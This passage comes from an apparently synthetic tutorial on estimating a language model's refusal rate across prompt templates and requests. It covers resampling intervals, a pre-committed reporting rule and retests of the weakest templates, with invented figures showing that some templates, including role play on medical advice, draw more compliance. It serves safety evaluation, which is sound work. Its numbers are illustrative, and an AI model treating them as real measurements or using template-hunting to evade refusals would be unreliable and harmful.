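The confidence interval depends on what the refusal rate is supposed to describe. For these 60 templates and 200 requests, the only uncertainty is about the cells not run, and the 95% interval is 85% ± 1.4 points. To describe other templates and requests of the same kind, the evaluator resamples both by drawing 60 templates and 200 requests with replacement, weighting each cell by how often its template and its request were drawn, and recomputing the mean. This is repeated a thousand times. Helm and Priebe resample shoppers and paraphrases together in the same way.

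In the invented grid, resampling gives an interval of about ± 5 points, while the formula implies ± 4. The resampled interval is somewhat too wide because resampling in both directions counts the randomness of single cells more than once. When a behavior never occurs in the sample, resampling returns zero every time, so the evaluator needs the upper bound for zero counts instead.

### When to report only the mean

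Before seeing the data, the evaluator can commit to reporting differences between templates only if the additive model beats request difficulty alone by at least two standard errors on the held-out cells and does at least as well in the rehearsal. Otherwise, the evaluator would report the overall mean for every template.

Here the gain on held-out cells is about two and a half standard errors and the rehearsal is consistent with it, so the evaluator next estimates the template distribution. The template averages, each over 20 cells, have a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and noise alone would produce 7.5. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and a Beta distribution with that spread has its 5th percentile at 75%.

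To find the worst template, the evaluator takes the three with the lowest averages and runs each on 50 fresh requests, which adds 150 calls. The lowest had refused 12 of its first 20 requests, or 60%, but it refuses 36 of the 50 fresh ones. The report for about 1,810 calls, 15% of the grid, then contains:

| Quantity | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate on this grid | 85% ± 1.4 points | 1,200 balanced cells |
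| The same for new templates and requests | 85% ± 5 points | Resampling of both |
| 5th percentile of template scores | 75%, plausibly 70% to 85% | Beta fit |
| Lowest of the three retested templates | 72% ± 11 points | 50 fresh requests |
| Requests with compliance under at least one of ten templates | 19 of 40 | Complete block |
| Role play on medical advice | 34 of 75 refused, 45 expected | Residuals |

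If the templates' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5.5, the additive model would gain only about 0.00004 on the held-out cells, too little to detect. Under the rule, the evaluator would then report 85% for all 60 templates, which would be off by about 2 points for a typical template. The evaluator should still warn readers that, even if the model refused all 20 requests run with a given template, it could comply with as many as 14% of that template's remaining requests.
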